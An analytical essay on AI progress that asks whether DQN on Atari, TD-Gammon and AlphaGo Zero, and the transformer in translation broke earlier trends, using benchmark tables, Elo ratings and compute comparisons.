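The table gives the 2013 results. "Linear" is the best of Bellemare and colleagues' feature sets, and "contingency" adds features for the parts of the screen under the agent's control. The human scores are an expert player's medians after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random | Linear | Contingency | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
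| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both linear agents on every game and the human on three. It was far behind the human on the last three games in the table, which Mnih and colleagues think need strategies that extend over long periods. They used the same network and settings for every game, except that DQN repeated each action for three frames in Space Invaders instead of the usual four. DQN ignores the screens in between, and with four frames it couldn't see the game's blinking lasers.

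In February 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*. The network now had three convolutional layers and trained for 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it beat earlier learning methods on 43 games. In Breakout the network learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced behind it and broke the bricks from there.

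To compare games with different scoring, DeepMind put random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (DQN − random) ÷ (human − random)

DQN scored 401.2 on Breakout, where the tester got 31.8 and random play 1.7, so its normalised score was about 1,330%. On Beam Rider it was 120%. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete many steps before earning any points, DQN scored nothing. Its normalised score was 75% or more on 29 games.

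The human scores are an unreliable baseline. The 2015 tester scored 1,652 on Space Invaders, less than half of what the 2013 player scored. DQN's score of 1,976 is therefore 121% of human level by the 2015 scores and 51% by the 2013 ones. AI Impacts' *Atari early* notes that the professional testers had two hours to practise and apparently weren't top players, since higher scores for some of the games are easy to find online.

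### Why there is no years-of-progress figure

There was hardly any prior trend in Atari scores to measure DQN against. Both linear agents in the 2013 table date from about 2012. The first trained for 5,000 episodes and the second for 10,000, so a year or two of better ideas doesn't fully explain the difference between their scores.

We can still illustrate the calculation by assuming that the contingency agent appeared exactly a year after the first linear agent, and DQN a year after that.

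| Game | Linear | Contingency | Predicted | DQN | Discontinuity, raw score | Discontinuity, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 5.2 | 6 | 6.8 | 168 | 202 years | 22 years |
| Beam Rider | 996 | 1,743 | 2,490 | 4,092 | 2.1 years | 0.5 years |

On raw scores, the same program is a large discontinuity in Breakout and well short of a moderate one in the other game. The Breakout figure is also extrapolated from less than one point of earlier progress. Rounding the contingency agent's score to 6.1 instead of 6 changes the result from 202 years to 179. On Space Invaders, the contingency agent did slightly worse than the plain linear one, so there is no progress to extrapolate. Averaging over games wouldn't help much, because the one-year gaps are invented.

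It is also unclear which earlier programs should count. Bellemare and colleagues tested a planner that spent around 15 seconds before each action trying out possible continuations on an emulator, software that imitates the console. It scored 290,700 on Asterix, while DQN scored 6,012 in 2015. If the planner counts, a chart of the best machine scores on Asterix would show no jump when DQN arrived. The comparison is unfair, though, because the planner, unlike DQN, could check the consequences of an action before taking it.

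Unequal training budgets also weaken the 2015 comparison. The earlier experiments trained for 5,000 episodes of at most 18,000 frames each, which is at most 90 million frames in total and far fewer in games that end quickly. DQN trained on 200 million. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues add in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that budgets counted in episodes favour fast learners, because in many games a better player survives longer and so collects more data per episode.

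### Hand-designed features with DQN's training budget

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) returned to linear agents to find out how much of DQN's lead came from learning its own features. They looked for useful assumptions in the design of DQN's network and wrote them into fixed features by hand, one at a time. The agents still learned with Sarsa.

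The old features were tied to particular tiles, unlike convolutional filters. The first new set, B-PROS, therefore records relative positions, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, wherever the pair appears. The second, B-PROST, also compares the current screen with the one five frames earlier to capture movement. The last, Blob-PROST, groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs and records the positions of blobs instead of pixels. This is a crude form of object detection. Blob-PROST has about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur.

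| Agent | Training | Breakout | Beam Rider | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier linear features | 5,000 episodes | 5.2 | 929 | −19.2 |
| B-PROS | 5,000 episodes | 13.5 | 1,529 | 4.9 |
| B-PROS | 200 million frames | 7.1 | 1,687 | 10.9 |
| B-PROST | 200 million frames | 15.0 | 1,809 | 18.9 |
| Blob-PROST | 200 million frames | 46.7 | 1,902 | 20.1 |
| DQN (2015) | 200 million frames | 401.2 | 6,846 | 18.9 |

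With no more training than the old agents, B-PROS beat the best of them on 41 of 53 games. In Pong, the result went from losing almost every point to winning. More data helped less consistently. With the larger budget, B-PROS improved on six of the nine games that Liang and colleagues used for tuning and got worse on three, including Breakout. The tests with more data also added random delays at the start of each episode, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, the results suggest that DQN's larger budget explains only part of its lead over the 2012 agents.

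Liang and colleagues judge Blob-PROST competitive with DQN overall but probably slightly worse. They ran it 24 times on each game, and the middle run beat DQN's score on 21 of 49 games. On three more, the difference was not statistically significant. The best run beat DQN on 32 games. Using the best of 24 runs overstates Blob-PROST's performance, but DeepMind's method also overstated DQN's. DeepMind trained DQN once per game, tested it every 4 million frames and reported the best version instead of the final one. DQN met DeepMind's own standard of 75% of human level on 29 games, while Blob-PROST's middle run met it on 20 and its best run on 34.

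DQN and Blob-PROST got very different scores on individual games. On Star Gunner, DQN scored 57,997 and Blob-PROST averaged 1,228, while on Frostbite, DQN scored 328 and Blob-PROST averaged 3,390. DQN tended to do better at shooting games and at games that require a view of the whole screen, such as Breakout.

This considerably weakens the idea that Atari needed deep learning. A linear agent with the right features could match around half of DQN's results. In *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL* (2016), Machado, one of Blob-PROST's designers, concludes that the assumptions built into DQN's network explain much of its performance.

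But Blob-PROST appeared two years after the first DQN paper, and its designers got their ideas by studying DQN, so it can't show that linear agents were about to reach those scores anyway. Its features also suit the flat, single-coloured objects of 1970s games and would presumably be little use on photographs, where a network can learn new ones. Liang and colleagues say they don't mean to diminish DQN's importance as an apparently stable combination of deep networks and reinforcement learning. The comparison mostly shows that a new method can far exceed the published scores and still be only slightly better than the old method could have been with more effort.

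### Both methods under the same rules

Machado and colleagues later ran DQN and Blob-PROST under the same rules on 60 games. They randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. They scored each agent on its last 100 episodes of training, so an agent that learned well and then collapsed got no credit for its earlier scores.

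| Frames | Breakout, Blob-PROST | Breakout, DQN | Beam Rider, Blob-PROST | Beam Rider, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12.3 | 14.2 | 1,200 | 694 |
| 50 million | 16.8 | 75.1 | 1,859 | 4,552 |
| 100 million | 18.6 | 57.9 | 2,126 | 4,977 |
| 200 million | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2,234 | 5,701 |

DQN led on Breakout by 401 to 47 in the earlier comparison but by only 35 to 20 here, partly because its score fell after 50 million frames. Breakout is also one of only three games on which the new rules lowered both programs' scores. Even so, DQN's score of 14.2 after 10 million frames is far below the 168 that Mnih and colleagues reported for nominally the same number of frames. Inconsistencies in how Atari papers count skipped frames could explain some of that gap.

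These runs allow a comparison like the compute-equivalent gain, with frames of experience in place of compute. On Beam Rider, DQN passed Blob-PROST's final score between 10 and 50 million frames, so it needed 4 to 20 times less experience to reach that level. The range is the same on Breakout, even though the two games differed by a factor of about a hundred in years of progress, because this measure depends only on when the two scores are equal.

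They don't represent all games, though. On Frostbite, Blob-PROST scored higher after 10 million frames than DQN did after 200 million. Liang and colleagues also found that DQN ran more slowly, processing about 20 frames a second on an ordinary processor, compared with 280 to 1,500 for Blob-PROST. At those speeds, the extra computing time per frame would cancel most or all of the time DQN saved by needing fewer frames on Beam Rider. A graphics processor raised DQN's speed to about 330 frames a second, so the practical case for DQN depended largely on that hardware, as it had for AlexNet.

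The gain also depended on the amount of training. After 10 million frames, DQN was better than simple hand-designed features on fewer than 20% of the games, and after 100 million the two were comparable. After 200 million, DQN was better on as many games as it was worse, and it had improved significantly since 100 million on only 18 of 60. Machado and colleagues conclude that the improvement over hand-designed features was less dramatic than in computer vision.

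### Atari after 2015

The later records came mostly from programs that built on DQN. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six extensions of DQN and set new records for both final scores and data efficiency. We can't tell whether DQN also changed the rate of progress, because the rate afterwards is easier to measure but there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) collected published training curves and calculated how many frames each new program needed to reach a fixed score. Sample efficiency, the inverse of that number, doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score chosen. The estimated doubling time was 11 months for DQN's own median score over 57 games. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell at a similar rate, halving every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's study.

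Researchers also used far more data. The largest number of frames per game rose 450-fold in about five years, from 200 million to 90 billion, or almost 48 years of play. Better hardware and parallel simulation made this practical. DQN had taken 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames, while in 2019 DeepMind's MuZero trained on 20 billion in 12 hours. The best median score doubled about every 12 months overall, but only every 23 months among programs limited to 200 million frames. Dorner infers that roughly half the progress came from more data and the rest from better algorithms and more compute, though the trend lines are based on few data points.

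Sample efficiency barely improved in 2016, then rose quickly in 2017 after researchers began to predict the whole range of possible future rewards instead of the average. Some later gains needed no new method, since two of the best 2019 results with very little training data were essentially Rainbow with different settings.

By 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. This may have come well ahead of expectations. *atari early* reports that experts surveyed about four years earlier gave a median 50% chance of a similar milestone by 2026. However, the forecast covered all Atari games, of which there are hundreds, so Agent57 may not have met it as worded.

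## Backgammon and Go: self-play in place of human games

In both backgammon and Go, researchers who had trained a strong program on human games later replaced those games with self-play, in which a program plays both sides and learns from the result. The two games are therefore better tests than Atari of what happens when a system stops learning from people. The Atari scores can't show this, because Atari programs were already learning from their own play before DQN.

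### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built two backgammon programs, Neurogammon and TD-Gammon. Neurogammon was a neural network that learned from recorded expert games. Its inputs were the number of checkers at each location and a few hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade. It reached a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) then described training a network on the outcomes of self-play instead, which led to TD-Gammon.

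TD-Gammon scores every legal move by its expected outcome and plays the best one. Like DQN, it learns by moving each prediction closer to the next. Suppose it gives White a 60% chance of winning, then 45% one move later. The error is −0.15, so training lowers the first estimate. Training also corrects the estimates for earlier positions, with a weight that is multiplied by λ for each step back. If λ is 0.7, the previous position gets 70% of the weight and the one before it gets 49%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction.

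*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares self-play networks with Neurogammon, which learned from human examples. A network that saw only the raw board roughly equalled Neurogammon after 200,000 games of self-play. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, self-play produced a much stronger program. The second comparison is the fairer test of the training signal because both programs had the same features. It also shows that human knowledge was still useful as an input after Tesauro had dropped the human examples.

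The table gives average points per game against world-class players. The figures for the two older programs are estimates, and those for TD-Gammon come from its matches.

| Program | Date | Points per game | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier commercial program | before 1991 | −0.66 | – |
| BKG | 1979 | −0.3 to −0.4 | – |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | 1991 | −0.25 | 51 |
| TD-Gammon 2.0 | 1992 | −0.18 | 38 |
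| TD-Gammon 2.1 | by 1995 | −0.025 | 40 |

The results of a few dozen games depend heavily on the dice, but Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played against the program, gave similar estimates after studying its play. BKG was probably the best program before TD-Gammon, so there had been no improvement for about twelve years and there is no rate of progress to extrapolate. The first TD-Gammon beat BKG's estimated score by only 0.05 to 0.15 points per game. Later versions needed further training and a deeper search to play almost as well as the best players.

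TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had answered certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and within a few years slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

### From backgammon to Go

Tesauro thought that the dice had made self-play easier. They lead to varied positions, whereas a program that plays itself without randomness can get stuck in a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that works only there. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go. The dice also help even randomly played games reach an end, which gives the program a result to learn from. And they make the value of a position change smoothly, while in chess a tiny change in the position can turn a win into a loss.

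Another advantage of backgammon is that a network can play better than a typical beginner by learning simple rules such as "exposed checkers are bad". Tesauro expected such rules to help less in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

Early experiments in Go and chess looked encouraging to Tesauro, but they led to nothing like TD-Gammon's success. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that two earlier self-play programs for Go, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. Self-play programs for chess did better but relied on hand-designed inputs. Self-play without human games took about 25 years to succeed in Go as it had in backgammon, so TD-Gammon's success did not mean that similar progress in other games was imminent.

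### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games, 100,000 of them by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). Its policy network learned to predict the players' moves and then improved through self-play. Its value network learned to predict who would win. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

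AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used no human games. A single network with random initial weights took in the board and produced both a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1 for the expected result. For every move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each one followed the moves with the highest total of Q + U until it reached a new position, which the network then evaluated. Q is the average value found so far after a move, and U is a bonus for exploring:

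U = c × P × √(simulations through this position) ÷ (1 + simulations of this move)

P is the probability the network assigned to the move, and c is a constant. The bonus favours moves that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search ends up trying them 400, 1,100 and 100 times. These counts are equivalent to 25%, 69% and 6%. The search has found that the second move is better than the network thought, so the network is trained towards the new percentages. It is also trained to predict the winner. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

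loss = (z − v)² − sum of [π × log p]

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π is a move's share of the search and p is the network's probability for it. If the network valued the position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.81. The second term is 1.10 and would fall to 0.78 if the network matched the search exactly.

A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search provides better training targets. In a sense, the network is still learning to imitate an expert, which is now the program's own search.

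DeepMind generated 25,000 games at a time and adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. Noise in the search and some randomness in the first 30 moves of each game provided the variety that backgammon gets from dice.

### The same network trained on human moves

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict moves from human games on KGS, an online Go server. It played better at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours. After three days, the human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3% correct against 49.0%. Yet Silver and colleagues found that the self-play version was much the stronger player, though they show the human-trained player's rating only on a graph. It was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177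 against 0.207. (A sentence in the preprint has the outcome result the other way round, but these are the figures in its table.)

Human games were the better choice when there were only a few hours to train. Self-play was better only with more training, much as some gains appear only at larger scale.

The 24 hours are clock time and don't measure how much computing self-play needed. AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own games, while the human-trained network learned from existing ones. It played 4.9 million games in three days, about 49 times the number of human games that Quanta Magazine reports for AlphaGo. At 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, that comes to more than 12 years of continuous play, so DeepMind must have run many games in parallel. The speed still surprised people. The forum post *alpha go zero comments* records its writer's earlier guess that learning from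 scratch would take anywhere from three months to years.

This experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because the network trained on human games got no further training through self-play. AlphaGo's designers had always combined human games with self-play. A fairer test would start one program from human games and another from random play, then train both by self-play.

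### How much dropping human games contributed

DeepMind had already built something close to the first of those programs. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same network design and self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. But it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features and an older method of evaluating positions by quickly playing them out.

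The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a gap of d points gives the stronger player a winning chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 75% for a gap of 200 points. A TPU is a Google chip designed for neural networks.

| Program | Started from human games | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
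| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | – | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training. The version in the table had a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, and beat Master 89–11. Its 327-point Elo lead over Master corresponds to an expected win rate of 87%, close to the actual result.

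Those 327 points are the best available estimate of what DeepMind gained by dropping human games, but they also include the effects of removing the hand-designed features and quick playouts. Some of the gap may also come from longer training. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, and a program that had started from human games had already made more than three-quarters of that gain.

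Much of the rest seems to have come from the network's design. Silver and colleagues compared the old and new designs by training four networks on the same self-play games. Replacing the plain convolutional network with a residual one, which has connections that skip layers, added more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together these changes would account for the whole 1,119-point gap between Lee and Master. The comparison is rough, since gaps from different tournaments don't add up exactly and all four networks learned from AlphaGo Zero's games, but it suggests that removing human data contributed fairly little.

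Extra computing power during play can't explain AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee, because AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many TPUs. The effect of training compute is harder to judge, because Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Lee trained for several months but don't give its total compute.

The ratings indicate that human games were unnecessary in Go and that starting without them did not reduce final strength, but that most of the improvement came from other changes. This conclusion is narrower than that of Quanta Magazine, which wrote that freeing AI from its dependence on human knowledge had removed a primary limit on how smart machines could become.

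DeepMind soon generalised the method. The encyclopedia article *AlphaGo Zero* reports that AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40 in December 2017. That is a lead of only about 70 Elo points, but it shows that DeepMind made the program more general without making it weaker at Go.

### The earlier trend in Go

According to Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts once named Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important possible discontinuity to check. The earlier trend is fairly well documented. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year, where a stone is the handicap that offsets one amateur rank. Progress was uneven in a contest against young players in training, where the handicap that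 programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but didn't fall at all in three others.

The trend already included at least one change of method. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. In 2006 a new form of tree search let programs benefit from faster processors again, and in late 2014 programmers began trying deep convolutional networks.

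The table converts AlphaGo's ratings into years of progress by taking 2,200 Elo points as the state of the art in October 2015 and adding 230 points a year, which is roughly one stone by DeepMind's estimate. The starting point comes from *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), which puts the weakest published version of AlphaGo at about 2,200, only slightly above the leading earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen.

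| Program | Predicted | Actual | Years ahead of trend | Added since the previous program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2,200 | 3,144 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2,296 | 3,739 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2,488 | 4,858 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2,660 | 5,185 | 11.0 | 0.7 |

By October 2017, computer Go was about 11 years ahead of its old trend, just enough for a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. But the gain came in four steps over two years, each adding less than ten years. The switch to pure self-play, the part that most resembles a move to experience-driven training, added less than a year.

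Hardware explains much of the first step. The weakest version of AlphaGo used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, while the largest used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage points out that hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength, and doubts that AlphaGo was far ahead of its rivals on equal hardware. But hardware doesn't explain all of the step, since AlphaGo's networks beat all earlier programs even without tree search.

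Adjusting AlphaGo Zero's figure is harder, because nobody has tested the older programs on comparable chips. Grace found that doubling the computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and fewer at higher levels. At that rate, a tenfold hardware advantage over the older programs would account for 1.4 of the 11 years, and a hundredfold advantage for 2.9. That leaves about 8 to 10 years. The Elo scale may also exaggerate gaps between programs that mostly play each other. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to reduce this problem.

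Go had also received little investment. Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the programs, and according to computer-go.info, companies began spending heavily in about early 2016, or somewhat earlier in private. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. Some of the jump therefore reflects a large company's decision to take Go seriously. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later made this point part of a general argument about neglected fields. Chess programming has a long and rich history, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in chess programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018. The largest it highlights is four years, in 2008.

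It is also unclear how surprising the jump was. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Brundage disputes that this was the general view. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year off. But the trend then slowed, so a newer extrapolation would probably have given a later date.

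Progress in Go looks slow over a longer period. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Image classifiers took three years to get from untrained to trained human performance on ImageNet.

### Simulators, clear winners and AlphaStar

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the complete rules of Go, which let it compute the exact position that any sequence of moves would produce, during both training and search. The rules also ensured that every game ended with a score and a winner, so a program could play millions of games without anyone having to judge the quality of a move.

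The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* contrasts Go, a tightly constrained game in which both players see everything, with most real-world problems, which are messier. Tesauro made a similar point in 1995, noting that a backgammon program can generate as much experience as it needs, while a program that trades in a financial market may have only a fixed historical record to learn from.

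Even with a perfect simulator and a clear winner, self-play may not be enough to learn a game from scratch. DeepMind had both when it built AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II. But StarCraft players see only part of the map, choose from a huge range of actions in real time, and may make thousands of decisions before anyone wins, so an agent that starts with random actions is very unlikely to discover a sensible strategy.

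DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, on nearly a million recorded human games before having it play against other versions of itself. DeepMind reported in 2019 that imitation alone made AlphaStar better than about 84% of ranked players, and that the later training took it above 99.8%. During the later training, DeepMind also penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from the behaviour it had learned from people. Two years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind still needed human games to reach the top level in a harder game.

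## From 2017: the transformer in translation and language modelling

In June 2017, four months before AlphaGo Zero, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google (2017) introduced the transformer, a new network design for translating text, in *Attention Is All You Need*. They trained it to reproduce existing translations, using 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and 36 million pairs of English and French ones. The systems it replaced had also been trained by imitation, so only the architecture changed.

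### Reading one word at a time

Most of the leading translation systems before 2017 were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state, which it updates at every position t:

h(t) = g(h(t − 1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the current word, h(t − 1) is the summary of everything before it, and g is a function with learned weights. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most common recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has learned gates that control how much of the old summary to keep or overwrite. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), Google's translation system GNMT used eight layers of LSTM cells to read a sentence and eight more to write the translation.

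The formula makes training slow, because the network can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and a recurrent network leaves much of that capacity unused. Developers can process several sentences at once, but memory limits how many long ones will fit. The formula also makes connections between distant words hard to learn, since information from the first word has to survive 99 updates to affect the hundredth.

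Researchers had already used attention to partly overcome the difficulty recurrent networks had in connecting distant words. It let the network use any word of the source sentence while producing the translation. Vaswani and colleagues built a model that used attention without recurrence.

### How self-attention works

In self-attention, each word's new representation is a weighted average of information from all the words in the text. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every word, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares a word's query with every word's key to set the weights, then uses those weights to average the values.

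Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and dividing these by √d gives the scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Without the division by √d, keys with many entries would produce very large scores. Softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word, and training would hardly change the weights.

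In an invented example with the three words "river bank flooded", d is 4 and the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1). Each value has one entry for "water" and one for "money" so that the result is easy to read.

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | e^score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0.5, 0.5) |
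| flooded | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.955, 0.045). The representation of "bank" was evenly split between its two meanings and is now almost entirely about water.

The calculations for "river" and "flooded" don't need the result for "bank", so a processor can do all three at once, and it can do the same for a thousand words. Attention also connects any two words in a single step, however far apart they are in the text. When a transformer is trained to predict the next word, the score for each later word is set to minus infinity to hide the answer. "Bank" would then give 0.88 of its weight to "river" and 0.12 to itself. Training still processes every position at once, although the finished model writes its output one token at a time.

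Self-attention is less efficient on long texts, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. By Vaswani and colleagues' formulas, a self-attention layer 512 numbers wide needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer of the same width for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document.

The full transformer runs eight of these attention calculations in parallel in each layer. It adds a signal for each word's position, since attention by itself ignores word order. Six layers process the source sentence and six generate the translation.

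### The translation scores

BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference. The table gives Vaswani and colleagues' comparison, with training compute in units of 10^18 operations. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | German compute | French compute |
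|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Att | – | 39.2 | – | 100 |
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| MoE | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| Deep-Att ensemble | – | 40.4 | – | 800 |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

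The big transformer beat the best ensemble by 2.0 points on German and 0.5 on French after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. The French result is uncertain because Vaswani and colleagues give 41.8 in the abstract and the table but 41.0 in the text. At 41.0, the transformer would still be the best single model, but two ensembles would beat it.

The transformer didn't set a record on every task. In a test of grammatical analysis, a lightly tuned transformer trained on extra data scored 92.7, while the best existing system scored 93.3.

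The older systems in this table appeared between June 2016 and May 2017, so it covers less than a year of earlier progress to extrapolate from. The next table applies the AI Impacts method to the first and last record in each category.

| Earlier records | Points per year | Predicted for June 2017 | Transformer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, single models (24.6 to 26.03) | 4.3 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 0.1 |
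| French, single models (39.2 to 40.56) | 2.3 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 0.1 |
| German, ensembles (26.30 to 26.36) | 0.09 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 23 |
| French, ensembles (40.4 to 41.29) | 0.97 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 0.4 |

In three of the four rows, the transformer is almost exactly on trend. The 23 years in the other row means little, because it comes from dividing by only 0.06 points of earlier progress. The single-model trends are fragile too, since the German one covers only four months. Still, recurrent and convolutional systems were improving quickly when the transformer arrived, and a gain of two points was consistent with that pace.

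*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) supports the same conclusion. It reports successive additions to a recurrent system that translated German into English. Attention added 2.2 points, feeding earlier attention decisions back into the network added up to 1.0, dropout and a better way of scoring matches together added 2.7, and a fix for rare words added 2.1. These gains were presumably easier to get because the starting system was weaker, but three of the four were slightly larger than the transformer's 2.0-point lead over the best German ensemble.

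*Algorithmic progress in language models* cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English to French translation with 61 times less compute. The compute needed halved about every six months, compared with every 16 months for matching AlexNet. But the 61-fold saving can't be credited to the transformer alone, because it also reflects three years of other improvements, including attention.

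### From no saving to more than 300-fold

The training compute figures in the 2017 paper look like the best evidence for a large jump, because the transformer did better than ensembles that used up to 50 times as much compute. The reduction in compute depends heavily on which systems one compares. Each ratio below is an older system's training compute divided by the transformer's.

| Comparison | German | French |
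|---|---|---|
| Big transformer and best single model | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Big transformer and best ensemble | 3.3 | 52 |
| Base transformer and best single model | 6.1 | – |
| Base transformer and best ensemble | 23 | – |

The base transformer has no French figures because it scored below all the older systems in that language. The other ratios are minimums, since the transformer scored higher than each system it is compared with.

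In a later forum discussion, someone checked a claim that transformers had reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 100. The results ranged from no speed-up to more than 300-fold, depending on the calculation. The highest figures came from comparing how much each system's score rose per unit of extra compute. On French, moving from the base transformer to the big one added 3.7 points for 19.7 units, while moving from a single ConvS2S model to an ensemble added 0.83 points for 1,050 units, so the transformer's return was about 240 times as high. The same calculation for German gives a factor of 3.

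Ensembles cause much of this spread. The GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles used about eight times as much compute as single models but added only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The transformer's advantage over them therefore reflects the inefficiency of ensembling as well as a better design. The comparison would be fairer if ensembles were the best use of extra compute for the older networks, but these results don't show whether a much larger LSTM would have done better.

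The choice of language matters as much. Developers of the older systems used 6 to 16 times as much compute for French as for German, probably because there was eight times as much French data. Vaswani and colleagues list the same training compute for both languages, so the transformer appears to save far more compute over the older systems on French.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation used in training by multiplying training time by the number of processors and an assumed speed for each type, so their estimates include time when processors were idle. Some of the transformer's apparent saving may therefore come from better use of the hardware, which lowers the estimate without reducing the number of operations a network needs.

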